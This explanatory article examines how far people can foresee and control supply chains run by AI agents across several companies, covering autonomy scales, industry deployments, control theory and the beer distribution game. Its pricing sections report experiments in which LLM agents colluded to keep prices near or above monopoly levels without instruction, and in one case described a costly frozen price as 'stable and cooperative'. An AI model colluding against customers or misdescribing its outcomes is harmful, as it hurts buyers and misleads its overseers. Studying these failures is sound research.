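# Limits of human understanding and control over autonomous supply chains that span several companies

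## What an autonomous supply chain across several companies is

A supply chain is the network of businesses that moves goods from raw material to customer, together with the money and information that travel with them. In an autonomous supply chain, software makes many of the decisions that buyers, planners and dispatchers used to make, such as how much to order, from whom, at what price and by which route. Large companies such as Walmart and Maersk already use such software for part of their buying. Each company chooses and instructs its own software, but the goods have to pass through all the companies, which creates a control problem that a machine with a single owner does not have.

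Suppose a grocer runs low on coffee. The shop's stock system counts what the tills have sold, forecasts weekend sales and orders forty cases from a wholesaler. It could also choose between two wholesalers on price. The grocer can see its own shelves and sales, and any stock information the wholesalers publish.

The wholesaler receives the order for forty cases along with orders from hundreds of other shops. Its software could fill the order, ration it, raise next week's price, or send a larger order of its own to the factory. It has no data from the shops' tills, so a double-sized order might mean that people are drinking more coffee or only that one shop has changed its forecast. The difference matters because swings in orders tend to grow as they move up the supply chain, away from the customer (the bullwhip effect). The factory's software could reschedule the roasting line and buy beans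 and packaging. It has data on the factory's own machines and the wholesalers' orders, but none from the shops.

A carrier then has to move the coffee. Its software could quote a price, accept the load and pick the route from a weight, two addresses and a deadline. Roy and Das (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* that freight buyers still mostly book on the carrier's terms: a small shipper types the shipment details into the carrier's portal, and a large one sends them over a data link in the carrier's format.

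Suppose the truck is two days late. The shop's system registers a missing delivery and orders another forty cases, this time from the second wholesaler, which buys from the same factory. The factory's software counts the extra order as new demand and buys more beans. Every program has done what its owner set it to do, and none of the companies has a complete record of what happened.

A tier is a stage of the supply chain, such as a shop, wholesaler or factory, and "upstream" means towards the source of the goods. An agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions for a company, such as placing an order. IBM's *AI agents in the supply chain* adds that the organisation sets the goals and constraints within which an agent works. A guardrail is a fixed limit on what an agent may do, such as a monthly budget that its orders cannot exceed.

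### Definition

The academic literature had no settled definition of an autonomous supply chain until researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed one. *Towards Autonomous Supply Chains* (Xu, Mak and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a self-governing supply chain whose "key structural entities" make and enforce their decisions "with little or no human intervention". A structural entity is usually a company, or a group of companies with shared interests, that controls the flow of goods, information and money at a point where businesses connect. The coffee wholesaler would be one. Only the key entities have to be autonomous, so a chain can meet the definition even if a grower at its far end still sells by telephone.

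"Make and enforce" covers two abilities, which the paper calls intelligence and automation. A company with strong intelligence but weak automation has software that proposes a good plan but needs people to carry it out. If the company is instead strong in automation and weak in intelligence, its software executes whatever plan it receives but cannot produce a sensible one. Xu and colleagues want companies to develop both abilities at roughly the same pace.

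The paper then contrasts supply chains with self-driving cars. A car has many components, but a single governing body, in the vehicle or on a remote server, coordinates them. The paper calls such systems monolithic and counts most existing autonomous systems among them. A supply chain has no such governing body. Each company may decide for itself, so coordination has to happen both within companies and between them. The units within a company all answer to the same management, but companies are tied to each other only by common rules and whatever they have agreed, and these ties can be loose. The Cambridge framework provides for ad hoc connections between parties that did not previously know each other, so the chain's membership can change while it runs.

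The definition leaves a gap, because a chain does not necessarily govern itself just because each key company governs its own decisions. Xu and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the companies are inclined to coordinate for mutual benefit, and by requiring well-defined rules of communication between them. Later in the same paper, however, they describe these companies as driven by their own objectives and potentially in competition. The assumption may well hold for a manufacturer and a supplier who have worked together for twenty years, but it is a lot to assume of companies whose agents have only just begun to trade. Coordination can also fail without any ill will, as it did with the duplicate coffee order.

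### The seven levels of autonomy

Xu and colleagues also offer a seven-level scale, modelled on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driving automation.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Offers supporting tools at most | Run every operation |
| L1, function automation | Performs separate functions that do not join up | Link the functions by hand and keep overall control |
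| L2, process automation | Runs a fixed sequence of functions and responds to predefined situations | Stand by, supervise, step in on request |
| L3, holistic automation | Runs all major processes, including some that involve outside companies | Guide and monitor; still make the decisions, above all the tactical and strategic ones |
| L4, limited autonomy | Makes its own decisions in specific functions, such as restocking ahead of a surge in demand | Decide the rest, such as which supplier to use, and handle complex situations |
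| L5, conditional autonomy | Performs all functions under predefined conditions | Answer calls for help in unexpected events |
| L6, full autonomy | Handles all situations, including unanticipated ones | Give little or no attention to daily running; turn to strategy |

The important step is from L3 to L4. (The paper's text misnumbers its two phases, but the names of the levels put the boundary there.) Up to L3, software carries out what people have decided, however much of the work it does, and from L4 on it makes the decisions itself. According to the paper, this change may seem negligible to people, because in both cases a person sits in front of a screen on which things are mostly going well.

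At L5, people must remain alert for unexpected events, but they can also be in a state of "mind off" for extended periods. These are hard to combine, because people may have to take over an unfamiliar problem at short notice. The paper does not resolve this difficulty.

The scale is designed to assess the supply chain of one enterprise. It allows for companies at different levels working together, and for real supply chains that may not fit neatly into any one level. But a grocer at L4 gets the same rating whether its wholesaler is at L1 or its wholesaler, factory and carrier are all at L4 too. With the L1 wholesaler, a person there reads a strange order from the grocer and may phone about it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) argues more broadly that existing autonomy scales, including this one, fall short for newer AI agents, and that the lack of proper levels creates a risk of disruption.

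### A simulated meat supply chain

Xu and colleagues built a prototype around a fictional wholesaler, the Cambridge Meat Company, to show that their framework could guide a working system. The company buys chicken, beef and lamb from producers and sells to restaurants and local shops, and logistics firms arrange the deliveries. One or more agents represent each party.

A person fills in an order form, which defaults to 50 kg of each meat, and clicks "Launch". The agents then select suppliers, place the orders, negotiate the delivery options, issue invoices and track the shipment on their own. They allocate tasks through the Contract Net protocol, an established method in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it and the first agent awards it to a bidder. Three sensors measure temperature, humidity and light, and the system uses the readings to monitor the condition of the meat and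 assess the delivery service.

The paper acknowledges that no actual meat or money moved, and that the system falls considerably short of a complete autonomous system, with low levels of both intelligence and automation. The agents follow simple predefined rules, including one that factors in price when choosing a supplier, and data travels only along predefined paths. The system still succeeds as a proof of concept, because agents for a producer, a wholesaler and a haulier can complete an order together after a single click.

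Its design also avoids the hardest part of the problem. One research group wrote all the agents, so no two of them had owners who disagreed. The screen also showed the whole conversation between every agent in the chain. A manager at a real wholesaler wouldn't see all of that, because most of it would be other companies' business.

### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed supply chains run by agents since the early 2000s, but industry was slow to adopt them. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) lists immature technology, poor compatibility with companies' information systems and a lack of trust in AI as the commonly cited reasons. The technology has improved considerably since then.

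The best-documented case of software dealing with another company on its own is supplier negotiation at Walmart. The software comes from the start-up Pactum, which Fortune (2021) described as targeting the "long tail" of suppliers, the many small contracts each worth too little to occupy a professional negotiator. *Procurement in the Age of Automation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023), based on three years of research at dozens of organisations, explains how such a negotiation runs. Buyers first choose which suppliers to approach and define the trades they would accept, such as a lower price in return for earlier payment, or sixty days' notice of termination instead of Walmart's right to leave at will. The chatbot then negotiates without the buyers, presenting the alternatives to a person at the supplier, who can make a counteroffer. It can hold 2,000 such negotiations at once. The article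 calls the results deterministic, with no possibility of surprise. That was a fair description of tools that choose among pre-approved trades, but it may not apply to agents built on large language models.

Estimates of how much Walmart saves differ. A Pactum co-founder told Fortune that a customer like Walmart gained between 2.8% and 6.8% in profitability on each deal. A company release gave an average saving of 3%, with agreement reached with 68% of suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. The MIT Sloan Management Review article gives 7% to 10%. These figures may cover different years, countries and measures. The survey results also differ, with 67% of suppliers finding the system easy to use in the article and 83% in the release. It seems safe to say that Walmart saves money this way and that it has extended the chatbot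 from small suppliers in one country to mid-sized ones in several. The article also reports over $7 billion of spending under automated negotiation at Walmart International, but that figure includes electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against each other under rules the buyers have written. Those auctions are automated markets and involve no agent in the sense used here.

By 2025 some of these systems were closing deals without human approval. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) distinguishes three stages of autonomy. In the assisted stage, AI drafts and people decide. In the semi-autonomous stage, AI adjusts terms within set limits. In the fully autonomous stage, it negotiates from start to finish within guardrails. Revilla and Saenz place Walmart in the fully autonomous stage because its AI agrees on replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin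 goods without human approval. Maersk is in the semi-autonomous stage, since its system negotiates but a human expert approves the final agreement. They add that the company, not the software, is responsible if the tool makes a mistake.

Replenishment terms are the conditions on which a retailer restocks, and placing the restocking orders is a separate decision. Companies have long automated parts of that decision with planning systems that calculate what a factory needs and when, but most managers in a 2021 survey cited by Xu and colleagues called their supply chain processes largely manual. In a more recent TechTarget article, *GenAI is ready for more autonomy, but supply chains are not*, the founder of a mattress manufacturer describes AI tools he built himself that revise his purchasing projections with every sale and every change in freight cost. He has stopped overbuying raw materials.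 David Vallejo, who heads digital supply chain at the software company SAP, says in the same article that businesses can let an AI system run "lights out", with nobody involved, for many lower-impact decisions, though he gives no figure for how many businesses do so.

Freight has seen the most activity. C.H. Robinson, the largest freight broker in the United States, told the *Journal of Commerce* that one of its agents had captured 318,000 tracking updates in a month from a single type of phone call (Johnson, 2025). In January 2026 it announced a pair of agents for missed pickups. One reaches outside the company by telephoning the carrier to find out what happened, and the other decides what to do next, up to a hundred cases at a time. C.H. Robinson says its newer agents for sea and air freight have delivered more than 80,000 price quotes, and that a single shipping task can occupy more than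 a dozen of them. Those agents all belong to C.H. Robinson, so their number reflects how complicated one company's automation has become and doesn't indicate whether agents of different companies deal with each other.

The freight forwarder Flexport uses its agents mostly in its own operations. Its chief executive, Ryan Petersen, told The Loadstar that an AI system that audits customs entries before submission had cut the error rate from 1.8% to 0.2%. According to Flexport's *AI agents that automate customs, cut costs, and remove friction*, the company's container-planning agent works under supervision, and its recommendations appear on the platform "for approval and execution".

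There is also a large volume of sales material. Pactum claims more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending under management, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending an agent negotiated. Project44, a logistics software company, sells an agent that negotiates with many carriers at once and credits it with 4.1% lower freight costs, according to FreightWaves' *Project44 unveils fleet of AI agents at customer event Decision44*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* gives the most extreme example, a hypothetical ship that detects danger in the Red Sea, reroutes itself around Africa and renegotiates delivery dates with customers, all within minutes. The article also includes a projection that 45% of the world's largest companies will have AI agents orchestrating their supply chains in 2029.

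Reports from inside the industry are less enthusiastic. Johnson found in October 2025 that most logistics professionals sense that agents are in use somewhere around them but have not yet changed how they work. According to Bain & Company's *The rise of autonomous, intelligent procurement*, many procurement departments are still running pilots and adding tools to old systems, though Bain sells transformation projects and so has reason to describe clients as behind.

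### Agents on both sides

In nearly all the documented cases, then, an agent either works inside one company or deals with a person at another. Some managers intend to keep it that way. Josh Medow runs Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical devices and diagnostic samples. His first internal chatbot failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones, and it became reliable only after he cut it off from the company's wider data. When TechTarget asked him about autonomous AI in situations with many parties and complex judgments, he answered, "I can't see that in the near future." The article gives the example of a shipment from Boston to London whose flight is delayed. Someone has to find another carrier, weigh the options for the customer, update the customs broker and warn the recipient, and each of them may have a reason to object.

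Vallejo sees the same reluctance among SAP's customers, who want a person in the loop when a decision involves several companies and affects commitments to their own customers, although that person mostly approves what the system proposes. He thinks the technology is probably ahead of businesses' trust in it. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, another supply chain software company, is less sure of the technology and says that agents are still limited in conditions their makers didn't plan for. Even Pactum, arguing for automation in an interview with Procurement Magazine (2026), leaves strategic suppliers and major contracts to human judgment.

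The boundary may not hold for routine business, because vendors sell agents to each side separately. FreightCaviar's *These Three Companies Are Creating Freight Broker AI Agents* shows a demonstration in which a broker's voice agent negotiates price with a trucking carrier. Paiziev's *What Is Automated Broker Calling?* (2026) promotes a voice agent that phones brokers and negotiates rates for the carrier. Two such agents could end up on the same call without either customer having planned it, since each company can automate its own side without consulting the other. A demonstration and a sales guide don't show how often this happens.

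In 2023, Genuine Cable Group, an American firm with 1,200 employees and tens of thousands of suppliers, was training a chatbot to negotiate its purchases. Its chief executive, Steve Maucieri, told MIT Sloan Management Review that he expected his own customers to send chatbots to negotiate with him. Maucieri can set the limits of his purchasing chatbot, but his customers set the limits of theirs. His suppliers may acquire their own, and each of those companies has other partners whom he has never met. Who, if anyone, can foresee and steer what all of these agents will do together?

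## Why one person may be unable to foresee or steer the whole

To foresee what a supply chain run by agents will do, a person needs to know the stock, orders and prices at every company and how each agent will respond to them, and needs enough time to work out the result before it happens. To steer the chain, the person also needs authority over the companies involved and an action that takes effect soon enough to matter. Maucieri, the cable company's chief executive, has most of this inside his own firm but very little of it outside.

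### The state of the chain

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* on the grounds that nobody has the whole picture. The knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle, a ship sailing half empty, or surplus stock that could cover an interruption. These facts are useful only briefly. They are also hard to summarise, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that such decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot".

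Tills, sensors and stock systems now record a good deal that only a foreman would have known in 1945, so the obstacle Hayek described is smaller than it was. Much of what remains is due to companies' commercial reasons for withholding information. The coffee wholesaler could send its stock levels to the factory every minute, but it may not want the factory to know how badly it needs the next delivery while they are negotiating a price.

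A map of who supplies whom also goes out of date quickly. *Control or laissez-faire?* (2010), an article on supply chain management, observes that new suppliers and relationships change a company's supply chain as soon as the company has mapped it from end to end. Agents that can choose a different supplier for every order would presumably make the map go out of date faster.

### How each agent will respond

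Even if every company published its stock and orders, one person might still be unable to predict what the companies' agents would do. If a wholesaler's software followed a fixed rule, such as "order forty cases when stock falls below twenty", anyone who read the rule could work out the next order. An agent built on a large language model has no such rule. Its owner writes instructions in ordinary language, and the model turns them into decisions by a process that neither the owner nor the developer can trace in detail. The same input can produce a different decision the next time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version, and the companies using it cannot always tell. So even the wholesaler may be unable to predict how its own agent would react to a price rise.

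Each response then prompts others. The factory's agent reacts to the wholesaler's order, the wholesaler's agent to the factory's new price, and the shop's agent to both. The speed of these reactions determines how much time a forecaster has. If the agents order once a day, a computer could run thousands of simulations overnight, but if they respond to each other within seconds, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010, a person has no time to work out what will happen.

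Each company can test its agent before letting it trade, but testing the agent alone does not show how it will behave in a market with other sellers' agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) made GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, the only seller in a simulated market and left it to find the most profitable price. It came close within 100 rounds in all three trials. A company could reasonably trust GPT-4 with pricing on that evidence, even though the test did not include a second seller's agent.

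There can be too many combinations of agent versions to test them all together. If each of ten companies may be running any one of four versions of an agent, the chain has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take about two years. A fifth version at each company would raise the number to 5^10 = 9,765,625.

Testing every combination is unnecessary if problems arise only between two agents at a time. Software engineers often choose their tests so that every pair of versions is tested together at least once. With ten companies and four versions each, there are 45 pairs of companies and 16 pairings of versions for each pair, or 720 in total. A few dozen well-chosen tests of the full chain can cover them all. Some of the best evidence on whether problems are limited to pairs of agents comes from pricing experiments.

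### Pricing algorithms that reach high prices on their own

Pricing suits such experiments because economists can calculate in advance the prices that competition and monopoly would produce. The competitive price here is the one at which no firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of all the firms would choose.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that set off this line of research. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and each let a Q-learning algorithm choose among 15 prices. The two algorithms began with no information about the market, could not communicate, and learned by trial and error. Each kept a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation was the pair of prices from the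 round before. That gave 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm moved one entry part of the way towards the profit it had just earned plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next situation. It picked prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry.

For each setting the researchers ran 1,000 sessions, and they normally ended a session once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the outcome with an index:

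Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On an index where 0 means full competition and 1 means the profit of a monopoly, the averages ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 across the settings. If one algorithm cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the higher price, although nobody had programmed them to do this.

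Researchers disagree about what such results mean, since some have shown that algorithms can end up at high prices simply because they explored too little. Calvano and colleagues answer this fairly well for their own case. When they removed the algorithms' memory, which made punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. It also fell, from over 0.8 to 0.16, when they made the algorithms put much less weight on future profit. The more practical objection is that the algorithms learn slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, although prices began to rise much earlier.

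Language models do not need that training period. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two firms each used GPT-4 to set prices over 300 rounds. Each round, the model received its costs, the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the round before. The instructions told it to maximize long-run profit and did not mention colluding or avoiding price wars. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two wordings. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more.

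Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the reminder that lower prices sell more, the average was 1.69. Without it, prices were considerably higher, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. Agents given either wording answered "Yes" every time when asked whether lower prices sell more, so the reminder added no new information. A shopkeeper choosing between the two texts would have had little reason to expect this difference. The researchers also told the agents to prefer early profit to late profit, which in theory makes high prices harder to sustain, but the average hardly changed. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was 1.79.

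In most of this work, every firm runs the same model, but real companies might use different ones. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four firms in a similar market and gave them models from four developers in eleven mixes, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each mix. When all four firms ran the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's figure was negative because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and the firms lost their customers, not because the firms competed.

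| Models in the market | Average of their single-model markets | Mixed market |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Averaging the single-model results would have predicted most of the mixtures poorly. Testing pairs does not reliably predict the result for the whole group either, since the six two-model markets averaged 0.36 and the market with all four models came to 0.02. Someone faced with a million combinations therefore can't rely on testing pairs to cover them.

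One participant could also make prices unstable for everyone else. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT but in only 11 of the 100 runs with it, even though GPT never ran more than two of the four firms in the mixed markets.

The individual rows call for some caution, because none of the seven differences remains significant on Lee's main test after a correction for testing seven at once. The result for Gemini and GPT reversed between two batches run a day apart, and Lee cannot rule out that a developer changed a model overnight. Each of the four models was the cheapest its developer offered, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

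It is uncertain how much of this carries over to supply chains, because the simulated firms are rivals, whereas a wholesaler and a factory are buyer and seller. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study of that kind of relationship, in which platforms and the sellers on them independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. Lee cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

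The experiments show that a forecaster with good information about each agent can still be wrong about the group, although the group's behaviour can be quite predictable once someone has observed it. Claude's single-model markets ended near the monopoly profit in 17 of 20 runs, so a researcher who had watched the first ten could have predicted the rest fairly well. In a real supply chain, however, the same conditions rarely recur with the same participants.

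### Authority, and an action that works in time

A person who foresees a problem may still be unable to stop it. The grocer can reprogram its own agent and put conditions in its contract with the wholesaler, but it has no contract with the factory. This difficulty long predates software agents. *Supply networks and complex adaptive systems* (Choi, Dooley and Rungtusanatham, 2001) argues that many supply networks emerge from their members' choices rather than from a single company's design. According to the paper, too much control reduces a network's innovation and flexibility, while too little makes work unpredictable for its managers, so they have to decide how much to control and how much to let emerge.

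Authority is of little use to someone who has too few ways to act. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), made this precise in his law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he wrote that only variety in a controller's responses can reduce the variety that disturbances produce.

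Suppose a coffee delivery may be running zero, one, two, three, four or five days late. The dispatcher can either leave the shipment alone or pay for a faster service that saves three days. If the dispatcher uses the faster service only for delays of three days or more, the coffee always arrives zero, one or two days late. Two responses can't reduce the six possible outcomes to fewer than three, because the same response to different delays gives different results, so at most two delays can lead to the same outcome. To make every delivery arrive exactly on time, the dispatcher would need six responses and would also have to know how late each truck was.

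The six delays amount to log2 6 ≈ 2.58 bits and the choice between two responses to 1 bit, which leaves 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates the law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

A manager watching the agents of ten companies has only a few responses, such as changing a budget, calling a supplier or switching an agent off, but the chain can go wrong in many more ways. Under Ashby's law, the manager therefore cannot keep every outcome exactly where it should be.

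A person may also have too little time to intervene. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two properties that make systems such as nuclear power plants prone to disaster. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when there is so little slack between its parts that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone does their job well.

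He also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems. Their complexity requires people close to the trouble who are free to investigate and improvise, while their tight coupling requires immediate, centrally determined responses. An organisation can't easily have both, and a chain of separate companies has no centre to issue the responses.

However, Perrow classed most manufacturing as loosely coupled. A factory can usually wait a day for a part, substitute another or draw on stock. Whether agents make supply chains tightly coupled depends on how companies use the agents. If agents forecast so well that companies feel safe running down their stocks, that slack disappears. A company could instead use the same forecasts to decide where extra stock would help most.

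### "I, Pencil" and the case against worrying

Nobody understands the whole of a supply chain run by people either, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that not understanding an autonomous one matters. Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) traces a pencil's cedar, graphite, metal and rubber back through the loggers, miners and sailors who supply them. No single person knows how to make a pencil from scratch, and most of the people involved don't know that they are helping to make one, yet pencils still reach buyers at a low price.

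Hayek uses the example of tin to explain how people can coordinate without anyone understanding the whole. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise. They need to know only the price, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without an order from anyone.

Hayek's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a supply chain is safe only if somebody understands all of it. It also weakens much of the case made so far, because people have managed for centuries without a view of the whole, authority over distant suppliers or Ashby's full set of responses. But Hayek's argument relies on particular conditions that keep goods moving, and agents may change several of them.

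A buyer who takes a high price as a sign of scarcity can be badly misled. In four of the 20 runs in which all of Lee's firms used Gemini, the price froze at 3.00 because every firm had happened to post that figure in the first round. This was far above even the monopoly price of 2.05, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents nevertheless described the situation in their notes as stable and cooperative.

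Supply chains also depend on local judgement. Hayek attributed the steady flow of goods to deliberate adjustments that people make every day, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". An agent can step in too, probably faster than a person, but it is less likely to phone about a strange order, as a wholesaler's clerk might. Each company saves money by removing that clerk, but it also removes an unplanned check on the companies it trades with.

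Companies that use similar models may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten buyers each have a one in ten chance of misreading a piece of news and doubling their orders. If they err independently, the chance that all ten do so at once is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and it reacts the same way for all of them, the chance is one in ten. A model update could also change the behaviour of all ten on the same day. In real cases, the chance of a shared error should fall between these two figures, because companies give their agents different instructions and data, and Fish and colleagues found that instructions alone can change behaviour a good deal.

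Automation also makes some decisions easier to investigate. Software can record every input and decision, whereas human buyers forget why they placed an order or never write it down. Investigators can also return software to an earlier point, change one input and run it again, which they can't do with a purchasing department. Fish and colleagues did this to find out why their agents kept prices high. They returned to early rounds of all 42 runs of their main experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 such replays, prices rose by 0.039 on average. That is small next to the gap of 0.45 between competitive and monopoly prices, but it shows that worry about price wars was part of the cause.

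The advantage is smaller than it sounds for a chain of companies. Each company holds its own logs, and a faithful replay needs all of them, along with the exact versions of the models that were running at the time. A model's written reasons may also differ from what produced its decision, so Fish and colleagues tested the effect of the notes instead of assuming they were accurate. Simulation is also limited across companies, because each company has to guess how its suppliers' agents work.

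### Keeping outcomes within bounds

People can sometimes keep outcomes within bounds even when no one understands the whole system. The dispatcher with two responses could not get every delivery in on time but could guarantee that none was more than two days late. If the shop keeps two days' worth of coffee in the back room, its customers won't notice the delays. Ashby's book deals with the "very large system", which is too big for anyone to specify fully, so a controller has to regulate it without knowing it completely.

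Buffers, such as stock in the back room, are an exception to the idea that only variety can reduce variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes this criticism and gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison in quite a complex environment, although it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. Spare stock, a second supplier or a spending cap can work in the same way, because each limits the damage from many different causes without anyone having to identify the cause.

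Limits that work for each company may not work for the whole chain. Suppose four companies in a row each prevent their agent from ordering more than twice what their own customer ordered. Every agent can stay within its limit, and the fourth company can still order sixteen times what the first company's customer ordered.

Whether a limit works also depends on how it is imposed. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) on pairs of competing firms run by language models. Telling the models in the prompt not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the agents did. The researchers could run that mechanism because they controlled the whole market. In a supply chain, it would have to be run by someone who can see across the companies and has some authority over them, and in most supply chains nobody has that job.

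## The beer distribution game, played by people and by AI agents

The beer distribution game is a classroom simulation of a supply chain, developed at MIT's Sloan School of Management in the 1960s. It has one product and four companies in a row: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player decides only how many cases to order each week. Researchers can repeat the game with the same customer demand, which makes it useful for studying why orders swing more widely the further a company is from the customer. Several groups have now had AI agents play the game.

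### Rules and delays

Each week a player receives a delivery from upstream, ships what the downstream neighbour has ordered as far as stock allows, and places a new order. The player still owes any shortfall, which becomes a backlog. The factory has unlimited raw materials. In a common version, each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case owed costs $1. A team's score is the sum of its four players' costs.

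Orders take a week or two to reach the supplier, and the goods take about two more weeks to arrive. The players cannot talk to each other. As Lee et al. (1997) describe the game, each player decides using only the orders from the next player downstream, so the player running the factory never learns what customers are buying. (This is a different Lee from the one who ran the pricing experiments.) In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight cases a week after that.

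A retailer can turn that single change in sales into a long series of swings in its orders. Suppose it likes to keep 12 cases in stock and each order arrives three weeks after it is placed. Every week it orders what it has just sold plus whatever is missing from the 12, ignoring cases already on their way. When sales rise to eight in week 5, it orders 12 cases. Stock keeps falling while the earlier, smaller orders arrive, so it orders 16, then 20, then 16 again. Then the larger orders start to arrive, and by week 11 it has 32 cases in stock. It orders nothing from week 10 to week 13. The wholesaler has seen weekly orders rise from 4 cases to 20 and then fall to 0.

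With eight cases leaving every week, the retailer needed 12 more cases in transit than before, so a single extra order of 12 would have been enough. But it ordered 32 extra, because it reacted to the same shortage four weeks in a row.

Research on human players centres on this mistake of giving too little weight to the supply line, the goods they have ordered but not yet received. Sterman (1987) found it among his players in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that appeared in *Management Science* two years later. Psychologists had documented many errors in individual judgement, but models of whole firms and markets rarely included them. The game let Sterman see how individual errors produced the behaviour of a whole system.

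Players make this mistake even in easier conditions. Croson and Donohue (2003), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, studied people in a similar four-stage chain. In the journal version, the bullwhip effect persisted after they removed its usual operational causes, and they attributed part of what remained to players neglecting the supply line.

### How sensible companies cause the same swings

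Better judgement would not entirely remove the bullwhip effect, because a company can have good reasons to order more erratically than its customers buy. Lee et al. identified four causes that can arise even when every manager acts rationally.

The first cause is forecasting. The coffee wholesaler from earlier treats a larger order as evidence of rising demand and adds some safety stock, and the factory does the same with the wholesaler's larger order. Batching also makes orders uneven. If a grocer sells ten cases a week but waits to order until it can fill a pallet of forty, the wholesaler receives no orders for three weeks and then an order for forty cases. Discounts lead customers to stock up and then stop buying, which can look to suppliers like a boom followed by a slump. During a shortage, a wholesaler that expects the factory to fill only half of each order has a reason to ask for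 twice what it needs, and it may cancel the rest when supplies recover.

Agents could reduce some causes of the bullwhip effect. Placing an order through an agent costs almost nothing, so companies might order in smaller batches, although half-empty trucks would still be expensive. Companies would still have an incentive to exaggerate their orders in a shortage, because doing so benefits the individual company whether a person or a program places the order.

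*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) derives a lower bound on how much demand forecasting amplifies orders. Suppose a company forecasts demand as the average of the last p weeks and aims to keep enough goods in stock and on order to cover L weeks of forecast demand, where L is the lead time. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in that target.

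When a new week enters the average and an old one drops out, the forecast changes by the difference between them divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. The order is therefore:

order = (1 + L/p) × newest week's demand − (L/p) × demand in the week that dropped out

If demand in different weeks is independent, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

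With a lead time of two weeks and a five-week average, the ratio is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12. Adding safety stock based on recent forecasting errors raises the ratio, so 2.12 is a minimum. The ratio is this high even though the company neither panics nor neglects its supply line, because the company can't tell whether one good week is the start of a trend.

If each company applies this rule to its neighbour's orders, the minimum multiplies at every tier. If the retailer shares its sales figures and every company forecasts from them, the changes in the targets add up instead, so L in the formula becomes the total lead time up to each tier (eight weeks by the fourth).

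| Tier | Minimum amplification, forecasting from the neighbour's orders | Minimum amplification, forecasting from shared customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.32 |

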